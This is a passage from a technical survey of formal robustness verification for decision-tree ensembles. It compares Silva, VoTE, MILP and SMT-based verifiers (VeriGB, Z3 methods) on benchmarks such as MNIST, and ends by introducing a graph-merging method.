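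*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) explains the same procedure in terms of stacked trees. A copy of the second tree hangs from every leaf of the first, a copy of the third from every leaf of those copies, and so on. This forms one enormous tree with a leaf for every combination of leaves from the original trees, but Silva uses the bounds to avoid exploring most of it. If a time limit stops the analysis, the labels found so far are still a sound over-approximation of the possible labels. For example, if the analysis returns {2, 7} for an image of a 7, robustness is undecided, but no allowed change can make the ensemble classify the image as a 4.

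The published pseudocode has two easily corrected errors. It replaces an undecided block with whole leaf boxes instead of only the parts inside the block, and it splits on the last tree without computing the labels of the final blocks. For example, suppose an ensemble has a single tree with two leaves, where one leaf gives the first class 5 and the second class 4, and the other gives them 1 and 0. The first class always wins, but the bound on the whole region cannot establish this, so the pseudocode splits the region and then reports instability without checking the parts. The C program that produced the measurements differs from the pseudocode by using a heuristic to choose the block most likely to contain a counterexample. Its later agreement with VoTE on the number of robust images suggests that it does not share these errors.

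### Why boxes are enough for ordinary trees

Ranzato and Zanella proved that Silva's answer is always correct if the abstract domain can represent the trees' comparisons exactly. That is, when a comparison splits the inputs in an abstract value into those that satisfy it and those that do not, the domain must be able to represent both parts exactly.

Boxes meet this condition for comparisons such as x1 ≤ 5, because cutting a box at a threshold gives two smaller boxes. Each side of a box in Silva can be open or closed, to record whether the boundary belongs to the box. If every side were closed, the interval for inputs with x1 > 5 would include 5, and those inputs would seem to reach a leaf that requires x1 ≤ 5.

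Boxes fail when a comparison combines features. Suppose x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and two trees both test whether x1 + x2 ≤ 1. If it is, the first tree returns 3 and the second returns −2. Otherwise, they return −1 and 2, so the sum is always 1. The comparison cuts the square of possible inputs into two triangles, but the smallest box around either triangle is the whole square, so splitting doesn't shrink the box. Even after the last tree, the analysis allows the first tree to return −1 and the second to return −2, for a sum of −3, and it reports a violation that no input can produce.

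Octagons solve this problem. An octagon here is a set of inputs defined by limits on single features and conditions of the form ±x_i ± x_j ≤ k. It can describe each triangle exactly if it can leave out a boundary. Ranzato and Zanella suggest octagons for comparisons of this form, and octahedra, which allow sums of more than two features, for longer ones. Both need more memory and computation than boxes. For a digit image with 784 features, a box needs 1,568 limits, while an octagon can have over 1.2 million. Silva uses only boxes, which are sufficient for the trees that standard training libraries produce.

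The theorem also requires the starting abstract value to match the set of allowed inputs exactly. It does when each feature may change by at most ε, because the allowed inputs then form a box. If the limit is on the straight-line distance from x, the allowed inputs form a ball, and the corners of the surrounding box lie outside the ball. A counterexample in a corner would be a false alarm, so Calzavara and colleagues used Silva only with a separate limit on each feature.

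*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) argues that such limits do not represent realistic attackers. Its method turns a tree and a description of the attacker into a small program, which a general analyser checks. This can model more kinds of attack, but Urban and Miné note that the method is not complete for ensembles, whereas VoTE and Silva are.

### What separate class intervals lose

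The theorem guarantees a correct answer but does not limit the number of splits. Silva computes a separate interval for each class, so it may need many. In the tree with the scores (5, 4) and (1, 0), the first class leads by 1 in both leaves, but the intervals [1, 5] and [0, 4] overlap, so Silva cannot rule out the second class from them. The cause is the same as for x − x, since separate intervals do not record that both scores come from the same leaf.

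The loss grows with the number of trees. With ten trees like this one, each comparing a different feature, the first class's total is between 10 and 50 and the second's is between 0 and 40. Each split that fixes a tree's leaf either raises the first class's lowest total by 4 or lowers the second's highest total by 4. The ranges initially overlap by 30, so every branch needs eight splits. If both leaves are always reachable, Silva must examine 511 blocks, 256 of which are final. Subtracting the scores within each leaf first would show at once that the first class always leads by 10.

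Octagons would not help here if Silva still compared the lowest total of one class with the highest total of another, because that comparison ignores any recorded relation between the two totals. Silva would have to bound their difference directly. VoTE's 2019 robustness checker also compared separate intervals, so this weakness does not explain why the two tools ran at different speeds.

### Silva's results on digits and motor signals

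Ranzato and Zanella tested Silva on the 10,000 standard test images of MNIST. Every pixel could change by one grey level at once, as in VoTE's whole-image experiments. For a forest of 50 trees of depth 10, the average time was 0.44 seconds per image. The slowest tenth of the images averaged 4.36 seconds and therefore took up nearly all of the total time. The slowest image took 42 seconds.

The way a forest was trained affected how stable it was. When scikit-learn builds a tree, it chooses each comparison by how well it separates the classes, measured by either the Gini index or entropy. For forests of 50 trees of depth 25, about 35% of images were stable with the Gini index and about 43% with entropy, although accuracy was almost the same. With a limit of one second per image, both figures are uncertain by less than two percentage points.

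The second task used Sensorless, a dataset in which each input consists of 48 measurements of a motor's electric current, and the model assigns it to one of 11 classes. Each measurement could change by 1% of its range. The boosted ensembles took much longer to verify than the forests. A forest of 30 trees of depth 10 took 213 seconds, while boosted ensembles of 30 trees took 1,031 seconds at depth 5 and 24,699 seconds at depth 7. For a boosted ensemble of 25 trees of depth 7, Silva settled 99.79% of the inputs within 30 seconds each but took almost 23 minutes on the hardest one.

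Ranzato and Zanella suspect that the shape of the trees is the cause. They trained the boosted ensembles with CatBoost, which uses the same comparison at every node of a level, and they think this makes more leaves reachable. The shape can't be the whole explanation, because CatBoost builds such trees for digits too, and Silva verified some of those digit models in a second.

### The 2020 comparison with VoTE

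Ranzato and Zanella then repeated VoTE's experiments on whole digit images and ran both tools on their own machine. They used models of the same size for each tool, but trained them separately:

| Model | Trees × depth | Silva, seconds | VoTE, seconds | Robust, Silva's model | Robust, VoTE's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 25 × 5 | 4 | 8 | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Forest | 25 × 10 | 20 | 11 | 24.2% | 25.7% |
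| Forest | 50 × 5 | 576 | 833 | 17.8% | 14.2% |
| Forest | 50 × 10 | 4,353 | 7,704 | 30.2% | 31.4% |
| Forest | 75 × 5 | 8,289 | over 7 hours | 19.4–20.2% | – |
| Boosted | 50 × 10 | 1 | 5 | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| Boosted | 75 × 5 | 1 | 4 | 91.3% | 89.6% |
| Boosted | 75 × 10 | 6 | 116 | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| Boosted | 100 × 10 | 147 | 974 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Boosted | 150 × 10 | 9,459 | over 7 hours | 91.8–92.6% | – |

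The paper reports that Silva was about 1.7 times as fast as VoTE on forests and about 6.6 times as fast on boosted ensembles. Each figure comes from the largest model of that kind that VoTE finished. Silva was 19 times as fast on the boosted ensemble of 75 trees of depth 10. VoTE was faster on one of the forests.

In the two cases where VoTE ran out of time, the tools had different kinds of time limit. Silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image, and it left about 80 images undecided in each case. VoTE had only an overall limit of seven hours, so a few hard images could delay the whole run.

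The robustness figures differ by up to 3.6 percentage points. The two columns describe different models, which could be enough to explain the gap. For the four forests that VoTE finished, its robustness figures match those in the 2019 VoTE paper to the decimal, while Silva's forests have separate figures. Ranzato and Zanella wrote that the reasons for the gap were unclear and that finding them would require a close look at VoTE's source code.

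Errors in the tools may also have contributed. When Törnblom compared Silva and VoTE in 2020, differences in their robustness figures led to the discovery of bugs in both. Ties are another possible source of disagreement. Ranzato and Zanella give an example of an attack in which Silva altered an image of a 7 until the forest scored classes 2 and 7 equally. Their definition counts any such tie as a change of prediction. A library that breaks ties in favour of the class listed first would predict 2 here, but it would still predict 7 if the tie were between 7 and 9.

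Ranzato and Zanella also stated that VoTE does not output counterexamples, which contradicts its developers' description of the tool in May 2019. In their paper on input-output mappings, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani wrote that a failed check returns the offending region and its output as a counterexample, and they printed a digit that VoTE had found, with the altered pixel marked. Their later paper on the refinement loop, which Ranzato and Zanella cite for the comparison, mentions only the results Pass and Fail. Ranzato and Zanella were right that VoTE had no formal proof of soundness and completeness at the time. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had listed such a proof as future work.

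### The 2021 rerun on identical models

In their April 2021 review, Urban and Miné repeated that Silva was generally faster than VoTE and could handle larger models. A month later, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani published a comparison of the two tools on a shared set of models from Silva's developers, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. On the hardest forest, with 75 trees of depth 5, VoTE was 1.2 times faster than Silva.

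The difference is small, and time-outs account for more than half of both totals. Each undecided image adds 60 seconds to a tool's total, so the ratio depends partly on how many images each tool timed out on. Each team had found its own tool to be faster, but the 2021 test is fairer because it used the same models and limits for both tools.

The difference in memory was far larger. On the same forest, VoTE needed 68 MB and Silva 51,328 MB, about 750 times as much. VoTE searches depth-first, so it stores only the current region and those that contain it. Silva stores a whole partition, whose number of blocks can grow exponentially with the number of trees. In the earlier example where ten small trees come first, a stored partition reaches 1,024 blocks, while VoTE never needs more than 12 regions at once. At four bytes per limit, a box for a digit image takes about 6 kilobytes, so 51,328 MB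 could hold about eight million boxes.

Because Silva stores its blocks, it can jump to whichever one seems most likely to contain a counterexample, even in a distant part of the region, while VoTE can choose only among the parts of its current split. Silva's wider choice helps only if a counterexample exists.

Memory also limits how many images a computer can check at once. VoTE checked 32 at once without difficulty, but 32 copies of Silva would need about 1.6 terabytes if each were checking an image as demanding as the worst one here.

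Calzavara and colleagues, who had developed neither tool, found the same limit in 2023. They tested Silva on a forest of 101 trees of depth 6 that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s, using about 4,200 test images. Silva left 434 images undecided with one second per image, 190 with a minute and 166 with three minutes, and allowing ten minutes did not settle any more. With ten minutes per image and a cap on memory, it left 342 undecided at 4 GB, 216 at 32 GB and 168 at 100 GB, which was close to all the memory the machine had. Silva probably ran out of memory on the remaining images before it ran out of time. The test did not include VoTE, so it does not show whether a depth-first search would have settled them.

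### How much the trained model matters

The choice between Silva and VoTE made less difference to the running time than the way the model was trained. VoTE's own results on boosted ensembles of the same size differ enormously between the 2019 study by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani and the 2020 comparison by Ranzato and Zanella:

| Trees × depth | Accuracy, 2019 | Robust, 2019 | VoTE, seconds, 2019 | Accuracy, 2020 | Robust, 2020 | VoTE, seconds, 2020 |
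|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 × 5 | 94.4% | 9.7% | 13,239 | 94.7% | 89.6% | 4 |
| 50 × 10 | 95.7% | 16.0% | 23,292 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 5 |
| 75 × 10 | 95.9% | – | unfinished | 96.0% | 91.9% | 116 |

With 75 trees of depth 5, VoTE took about 3,300 times as long in the first study as in the second. The computers cannot explain the gap, because VoTE's times on forests were almost the same in both studies (7,636 and 7,704 seconds for 50 trees of depth 10). The boosted models must have differed. They were about equally accurate, but the 2020 models were far more robust.

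One likely cause is the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new tree in a boosted ensemble corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Ranzato and Zanella used CatBoost's default. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani do not give a learning rate in their 2019 study of the refinement loop, but in their paper on input-output mappings from the same year, they had raised it to 0.5 because the default gave poor accuracy. They probably used 0.5 again, because the two papers report the same accuracy and robustness for three of the six boosted models on the collision task, and the results for the other three are within 0.2 percentage points.

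A high learning rate could plausibly make verification harder, because it changes which trees the training produces. At a low rate, each tree removes only a little of the error, so the next tree is fitted to nearly the same errors and tends to push the output in the same direction. At a high rate, later trees may have to undo more of what earlier ones did. The trees' values would then offset each other, like those of Trees 1 and 2 in the three-tree example, and the interval bound would be looser. Larger leaf values alone cannot make verification harder, since multiplying all of them by the same number changes neither the winner nor how the intervals compare.

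The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because none of these papers varied only the learning rate. VoTE's developers got poor accuracy with the default learning rate, yet the 2020 models reached about 95% with it, so something else in the training must have differed too. For example, VoTE's developers trained their boosted models on a graphics card, while Ranzato and Zanella mention only an ordinary processor.

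*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) used an integer-programming verifier, whose times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds and depended largely on the dataset. That verifier took about ten times as long on random forests as on boosted ensembles, whereas Silva took far longer on boosted ensembles for the motor signals.

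## Integer programming and SMT solvers: handing the whole problem to a general tool

VoTE and Silva use their own code to bound the output and split the region. A verifier can instead translate the ensemble and the property into a standard mathematical form and leave the search to a general-purpose solver. Two kinds of solver suit tree ensembles. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers minimise or maximise a linear expression when some variables must be whole numbers. SMT solvers decide whether any values satisfy a logical formula that includes arithmetic. Both can give exact answers, but both can take exponential time because the problem is NP-complete.

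### The MILP encoding

Kantchelian and colleagues designed their encoding in 2016 to find the smallest change to an input x that alters the prediction. It describes the changed input x′ by the comparisons that x′ satisfies, since these determine which leaves it reaches. There are two main groups of variables:

- Each distinct comparison has a predicate variable p, which is 1 if x′ satisfies the comparison and 0 if not. Trees that make the same comparison share one variable.
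- Each leaf has a leaf variable l, which is 1 if x′ reaches the leaf and 0 if not.

Four kinds of linear constraint make these variables behave like the trained model:

1. **Ordering.** If the trees compare a feature with the thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K, then p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K. For example, a value that is at most 2 is also at most 5.
2. **One leaf per tree.** The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
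3. **Agreement between leaves and comparisons.** At a node with predicate variable p, the leaf variables on the "true" side add up to at most p, and those on the "false" side to at most 1 − p. If p is 1, every leaf on the "false" side must therefore be 0.
4. **Changed label.** If vᵢ is the value of leaf i, the ensemble's output is the sum of all vᵢlᵢ. This sum must be at least 0 if the original output was negative, and at most 0 if it was positive.

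Only the predicate variables need to be declared as integers. Once each of them is 0 or 1, the third constraint leaves one possible leaf in every tree, and the second sets that leaf's variable to 1. Treating the leaf variables as continuous gives the solver fewer variables to branch on. The encoding grows only linearly with the size of the model, and it avoids "big-M" constraints, which switch an inequality off by adding a large constant to one side and often lead to weak bounds.

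The solver minimises the distance between x and x′. The thresholds on a feature split its range into intervals, and all values in an interval lead to the same leaves, so the solver only needs to consider the value in each interval that is closest to the original. A feature with K thresholds therefore has K + 1 possible distances from its original value, which a weighted sum of its predicate variables can express.

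Suppose a feature of x has the value 3 and the trees compare it with 2 and 5. Moving it to 2 or below requires a change of 1, leaving it between 2 and 5 requires no change, and moving it above 5 requires a change of 2. The expression 2 + p₁ − 2p₂ gives these changes. Adding such expressions over all features gives the total change. Squaring each change before adding gives the squared straight-line distance, and replacing each non-zero change with 1 gives the number of changed features. For robustness at ε, where the largest change to a single feature matters, the encoding has one more variable b, which must be at least as large as every feature's change, and the solver minimises b.

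An input must lie strictly beyond a threshold to reach the leaves on the other side. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore add a margin of 0.0001, which is about as large as the solver's numerical tolerance. Their results are exact up to errors of that size.

Further linear constraints can exclude invalid inputs. For example, if three binary features represent red, green and blue, exactly one should be 1. The comparison "feature < 0.5" is then true for the other two, so the three predicate variables must add up to 2.

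The same kind of encoding is common outside verification, when people want to find the input with the best predicted result. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses it for random forests, boosted trees, and trees whose leaves hold linear functions instead of constants.

### The linear relaxation

A MILP solver usually starts by dropping the requirement that variables be whole numbers. This gives the linear relaxation, which is much easier to solve. Every input to the model still corresponds to a solution, so the lowest output in the relaxation cannot be higher than the model's true minimum. The relaxation is therefore an abstraction, like the interval bound, but it can be tighter because the trees share variables.

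The three-tree example shows the difference. Let p stand for x1 ≤ 5 and q for x2 ≤ 5. The trees' outputs are then

- Tree 1: 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1
- Tree 2: −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p
- Tree 3: q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.5q

Trees 1 and 2 add up to 1 for any value of p, even a fraction. The whole sum is 1.5 + 0.5q, which has its minimum of 1.5 at q = 0. This is the true minimum, whereas the interval bound was only −2.5, and it proves the property without any splitting.

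If every tree has a single comparison, the relaxation gives the exact minimum over a box. Replacing the leaf variables with p and 1 − p, as above, leaves only the ordering constraints and the limits 0 and 1. A linear expression under such constraints always has a minimum at which every variable is 0 or 1.

Deeper trees can make the relaxation loose. Suppose an ensemble has a single feature x and two trees:

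- The first tree gives 6 if x ≤ 2, 1 if x is above 2 but at most 5, and 2 if x is above 5. It compares x with 5 first and then, if x ≤ 5, with 2.
- The second tree gives −4 if x ≤ 2 and otherwise 0.

The real sums are 2, 1 and 2, so the output is always positive. The interval bound gives a minimum of 1 − 4 = −3, and the relaxation gives −0.5. The relaxation reaches this value by setting both predicate variables to 0.5. It then splits the first tree equally between the leaves worth 1 and 2, for an output of 1.5, and the second equally between −4 and 0, for an output of −2. These weights are inconsistent, because the first tree puts none on its leaf for x ≤ 2 while the second puts half on such a leaf.

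The solver handles fractional values by branch and bound. It picks a variable that should be a whole number, sets it to 0 in one subproblem and 1 in another, and solves the relaxation of each. It discards any subproblem that the bound already settles. In this example, branching on x ≤ 2 gives minimums of 2 and 1, so one split proves that the output is positive. Branch and bound refines an abstraction by splitting, as VoTE's loop does. However, it splits at one threshold at a time, while VoTE splits along all the leaf boxes of a tree.

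Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, describe the same false solution for a tree that compares a feature with 5 and then 2. They propose constraints that switch off larger groups of leaves. In the example, two of the first tree's leaves require x > 2, so the sum of their variables can be at most 1 − p, where p stands for x ≤ 2, and this removes the contradiction. They proved that such constraints eliminate every false corner of the relaxation when all the comparisons are on one feature. With more features, the constraints often gave much tighter bounds but did not generally make the solver faster. Another of their formulations has no false corners for a single tree with any number of features, and it saved time on some ensembles with few trees.

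Searching for the smallest change adds another source of looseness. For Tree 1 alone and an input with x1 = 4, the output 4p − 1 is positive at p = 1, and x1 must increase by 1 to cross the threshold at 5. The relaxation can bring the output down to 0 by lowering p only to 0.25, so it gives a distance of 0.75 instead of 1. In a model with many features, it can make partial changes to many comparisons at once while keeping the distance counted for each feature small.

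This may be why the relaxation did poorly as a verifier on its own. Chen and colleagues found that its lower bounds on the smallest change were far below the exact values, even though solving it took about as long as solving the full MILP.

### What MILP verification costs

Kantchelian and colleagues ran the commercial solver Gurobi on 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s. They compared a random forest and a boosted ensemble with five other models, including a neural network. The two tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, but the smallest changes to the images were enough to alter their predictions under all four distance measures. The results for the neural network and one other model came from attacks that may have missed smaller changes, so the comparison is not fully even.

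On one hardened ensemble, the solver was still running after a day, so they started Gurobi from the result of a fast attack and used its best solution after an hour as an upper bound on the smallest change. This ensemble had been trained to resist changes to a limited number of pixels, and by that measure it was the most robust of all the models, but by the other three distances it was less robust than the ordinary boosted ensemble. A result for one kind of change therefore may not carry over to another.

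*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* measured the same encoding in 2025 with SCIP, an open-source solver, on six datasets and eight training methods, using one processor core per run. For each dataset, the study chose an ε intended to allow about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions to be changed. SCIP then searched for any input change within ε that altered the prediction, which can be much easier than finding the smallest such change.

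Checking a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and forests took about ten times as long as boosted ensembles. The study had tuned the number of trees and their depth separately for each method, so differences in size may explain part of that gap. On each dataset, the slowest models took about 100 times as long as the fastest. The models that were fastest to verify were also among the less robust.

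In a separate test on forests, the study varied the number of trees from 5 to 125 and the depth from 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both. Using a tenth as many trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. For the two forest-training methods that gave the best robustness for little training time, verification took 10 to 100 times as long as training. This slows down tuning a model for robustness, because every candidate has to be verified.

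*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) looks for the input with the highest predicted value. It solved small and medium-sized problems within minutes. For larger ones, it cuts every tree off at a chosen depth, which gives an upper bound on the output that tightens as the depth increases. Increasing the depth is another way to refine an abstraction, because it adds detail to the trees without splitting the input region.

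### The SMT encoding

An SMT solver receives the model and the opposite of the property as one formula. For the three-tree example, the formula requires x1 and x2 to lie in [4, 6] and

If(x1 ≤ 5, 3, −1) + If(x1 ≤ 5, −2, 2) + If(x2 ≤ 5, 1, 0.5) ≤ 0.

Here If(c, a, b) equals a when the condition c holds and b otherwise. In a deeper tree, a and b are themselves If-expressions, nested like the tree's nodes. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they are a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", as it does for this formula, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

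The solver tries truth values for the comparisons and uses arithmetic to work out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it, adds a rule forbidding that combination, and goes back to try the remaining possibilities. For formulas built from linear comparisons and sums, this process always ends with a correct answer, given enough time and memory.

### VeriGB

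*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) presents VeriGB, which uses the SMT solver Z3. VeriGB encodes each tree as a formula with one alternative per leaf. Each alternative combines the comparisons on the path to that leaf with the condition that the tree's output equals the leaf's value.

VeriGB makes the solver's task easier in two ways. Before calling Z3, it uses a simple threshold check to remove every leaf that no input within ε can reach. It also runs a separate query for each wrong class to check whether that class can score higher than the predicted one. These queries can run in parallel, and all of them can stop once one finds a counterexample.

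The authors tested VeriGB on 200 digit images, on a machine with 36 processor cores and with a limit of 10 minutes per image. At ε = 1, some of the results were:

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
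| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

At depth 8, Z3 left so many images undecided that the share of robust ones could be anywhere from 29% to 70.5%. The low percentages for 100 deep trees therefore do not mean that these models are fragile.

The solver's running time is also hard to predict from the query. With 50 trees of depth 8, VeriGB proved 40% of the images robust at ε = 3 and 42.5% at ε = 5. Any image that is robust at ε = 5 is also robust at ε = 3, so if both tests used the same 200 images, Z3 must have timed out at ε = 3 on at least five images that it proved robust at ε = 5.

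More features did not necessarily make verification harder. Colour images of traffic signs have 3,072 features, compared with 784 for the digits, and belong to 43 classes instead of 10, but verification timed out on only about 1% of them, even with large models. For models that predict house prices, VeriGB checked whether changing six floor-area features by up to 160 square feet could move the predicted price by more than $100,000. With 500 trees, 16% of queries timed out, and none did with fewer.

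Einziger and colleagues also compared digit-recognition models with almost the same accuracy. They proved 53% of the images robust for 100 trees of depth 4, but only 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20. Z3 settled every image for the deeper model, so the lower figure reflects a lack of robustness.

### Finding all the inputs that violate a property

A single counterexample does not tell engineers which other inputs are unsafe. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model…*, wanted to place a filter in front of a model so that other software could handle the inputs on which it fails. Their formula states each path as a rule: if all the comparisons on the path hold, the tree's output is the value of its leaf. They then call Z3 repeatedly to find boxes that contain all the violations:

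1. Z3 finds a violating input, which becomes the first, tiny box.
2. The method tries to extend the box in both directions along each feature, by a hundredth of the feature's range at a time. If Z3 finds a violation in the added strip, the box grows to include it. Otherwise, the method records the strip as free of violations.
3. When the box can't grow any further, the method may cut it into pieces, using the edges of the violation-free strips. It discards outer pieces in which Z3 finds no violation.
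4. Z3 searches for a violation outside the boxes found so far. If there is one, the method starts again from it. If not, the boxes cover every violation.

The boxes may also contain harmless inputs, which the filter blocks too. Listing only the violating leaf combinations would be more precise, but even 100 trees with two leaves each have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

Sato and colleagues tried the method on 100 boosted trees of depth 3 that predict house prices from seven features. The model broke a rule that a house with at least 7,000 square feet of living area should cost at least $500,000. Finding the box where it broke this rule took 822 calls to Z3 and about 18 minutes, and cutting the box reduced its volume by 26%. The model also broke, in two separate boxes, a rule that every price should be above $50,000. Z3 proved with a single call that took less than a second that no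 predicted price reaches $10 million.

They then repeated this proof with larger models, each time with a single call to Z3:

| Trees | Depth | Most leaves possible | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 800 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 4 | 1,600 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 3 | 1,600 | 648 |
| 100 | 10 | 102,400 | 4,544 |
| 300 | 3 | 2,400 | 52,133 |

Sato and colleagues concluded that depth affects the time most, because each extra level can double the length of the formula. For a given number of leaves, however, having more trees took longer than having deeper ones. Going from 100 to 200 trees and going from depth 3 to depth 4 both double the possible leaves, but the solver took about 190 times as long with the extra trees as with the extra depth. The gap was much smaller for the rule about large houses, where calls averaged 35 seconds with the extra trees and 23 with the extra depth. VoTE's running times also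 depended more on the number of trees than on their depth.

In 2019, they considered the method practical for finding the boxes with fewer than about 200 trees of depth below 5. Search times were erratic even within that range. For the rule about large houses, the whole search took 34,333 seconds with 13 features but 449 seconds with 14.

### Checking physical rules in 2026

Kumar's earthquake study, published in March 2026, also used Z3. Its models predict lateral spreading, the sideways ground movement described earlier, from the depth of the groundwater, the distance to a free face, the slope and the strength of the shaking. The four rules were:

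- **A:** The model should not predict spreading if the groundwater is more than 5 m deep.
- **B:** Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.
- **C:** The model should not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face under weak shaking (below 0.35 g).
- **D:** The model should not predict spreading under the conditions of rule C if the ground is also almost flat.

Besides boosted trees, Kumar tested explainable boosting machines. These models add up one step function per feature and more for pairs of features, so they also translate into nested If-expressions. Some models had monotone constraints, a training option that forces the output to move only one way as a feature rises.

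| Model | Accuracy | Rules that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | none |
| Boosted trees, three features constrained | 69.3% | B |
| Explainable boosting machine | 80.1% | none |
| The same, shaking constrained | 70.5% | B |
| The same, all four features constrained | 67.2% | B, C, D |

Monotone constraints guarantee rule B directly but not the other rules, because they fix the direction of an effect and not the level of the output. Even the fully constrained model violated rule A, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at a groundwater depth of 5.003 m. The verifier was useful because it identified which rules still failed after each round of training.

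Kumar also compared Z3 with a search over a regular grid. The grid search tried 200 values of each feature, running the boosted model on 1.6 billion inputs. It took 184 seconds and found no violation of rule C, while Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay in a strip 5 metres wide along the distance feature, narrower than the grid spacing.

Larger formulas took longer to solve. The boosted model has 2,380 leaves, while the explainable boosting machine needed about 26,000 If-expressions, most of them for pairs of features. A version of the solver specialised for this kind of arithmetic still took 1,331 seconds to find the explainable boosting machine's violation of rule C.

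### A solver inside a splitting loop

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, combined Z3 with a loop that splits the input space. They first remove the leaves that the question makes unreachable, then run Z3 with a time limit. If it runs out of time, they split the region at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable in the two halves, and repeat the procedure on each half. The halves can run on different computers. If the user stops early, the answers for finished regions are still valid, and the unfinished regions show where the difficulty lies.

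Splitting helped more with some questions than others. For robustness on digits, about 80% of the roughly 5,000 leaves were unreachable, and once these were removed, Z3 could solve the rest without splitting. Another model used the words in a video's title and description to predict how often people would watch it. The question was whether adding one word could change the prediction a hundredfold. This left most of the words unconstrained, so fewer leaves were unreachable, and only splitting eliminated all the time-outs.

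The method accepts any question that an SMT formula can express. In one digit experiment, each pixel could change by up to 75 grey levels and all pixels together by up to 3,000, and the model had to give the wrong digit a probability of at least 99%. Z3 answered each question in 10 to 45 seconds for a model with 50 boosting rounds. In an experiment on football data, Z3 proved that no two-pass sequence in midfield that included a backward pass could have a predicted chance above 10% of scoring soon. When the second action could be a dribble, it found sequences that exceeded 10%.

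### General solvers compared with the abstraction-refinement loop

The main strength of a MILP solver is that its bound accounts for the comparisons that trees share. In the earlier example with ten small trees, VoTE has to check 4,095 regions if it splits on those trees first. The relaxation proves the property without splitting, because p cancels out of the sum as before.

SMT solvers can instead reuse information from failed branches. VoTE may have to detect the conflict between Trees 1 and 2 again in every region it visits, whereas an SMT solver can record once that two leaves are incompatible and apply this everywhere. Recording conflicts works best when they involve few comparisons. If a branch fails because the total output is too high, the cause may include a leaf from almost every tree, and a rule that forbids this one combination excludes very little.

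General solvers do not fully exploit the fact that leaves are boxes. VoTE can check whether two boxes overlap by comparing the ends of their intervals, and it can bound the whole ensemble by reading each leaf once. A MILP solver has to solve a linear program with a variable for every leaf, possibly thousands of times. It also does not use the fact that a group of boxes has a point in common whenever every pair overlaps, which simplifies the search for possible leaf combinations. For simple properties, an interval bound is worth trying first. With 300 trees, Z3 took over 14 hours to complete Sato and colleagues' proof that prices stay below $10 million. An interval bound would have proved this immediately if the trees' highest leaves had added up to less than $10 million.

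New properties are easier to add to a solver than to VoTE. For Kumar, each rule was another query, and limiting the total change to a digit needed only one extra condition. VoTE could handle that limit too, since the smallest total change needed to reach a box is easy to calculate, but someone would have to program the check. Conditions that link several features, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 10, are harder for VoTE because they may hold in only part of a box. A MILP or SMT solver accepts them directly if they are linear. Questions about two inputs at once need a second copy of the ensemble, which doubles the size of the formula.

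None of these studies ran a general solver and VoTE on the same models, so their times do not show which is faster. A different specialised method, which merges trees in a graph, has been compared directly with a general solver. According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), that method is orders of magnitude faster than the exact MILP and gives tighter bounds than the MILP's linear relaxation.

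## Merging trees in a graph, and the ensembles that are easy to verify

Chen and colleagues introduced the merging method in a 2019 paper, which represents an ensemble as a graph that links leaves with overlapping boxes. VoTE tightens its bound by splitting the input region into smaller ones, whereas the merging method keeps the region whole and combines trees, so that the bound no longer adds up leaves that no single input can reach together. Other researchers have since changed the training to produce ensembles in which such combinations of leaves cannot arise within ε of an input. The plain interval bound is already exact for these ensembles.

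### A single tree

Checking one tree is easy, because a verifier can examine each leaf separately. Suppose a leaf's box has the interval (l, r] for some feature, and the input x has the value v. If v lies in the interval, the feature can stay the same. If v is above r, it must fall by v − r, and if v is at or below l, it must rise by just over l − v. The largest change over all features is the distance from x to the leaf. The smallest distance to any leaf with a different label is r*, the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction.

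Writing out a full box for each of n leaves takes time proportional to n times the number of features. Chen and colleagues avoid this by updating a single box as they traverse the tree. Each step down changes one interval, and each step back restores it, so the total time grows linearly with the size of the tree.

### Leaf combinations as cliques

Chen and colleagues represent an ensemble as a graph with one node for each leaf whose box overlaps the region of interest. An edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so edges only join leaves of different trees. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. The cliques that contain one leaf from each tree are exactly the leaf combinations.

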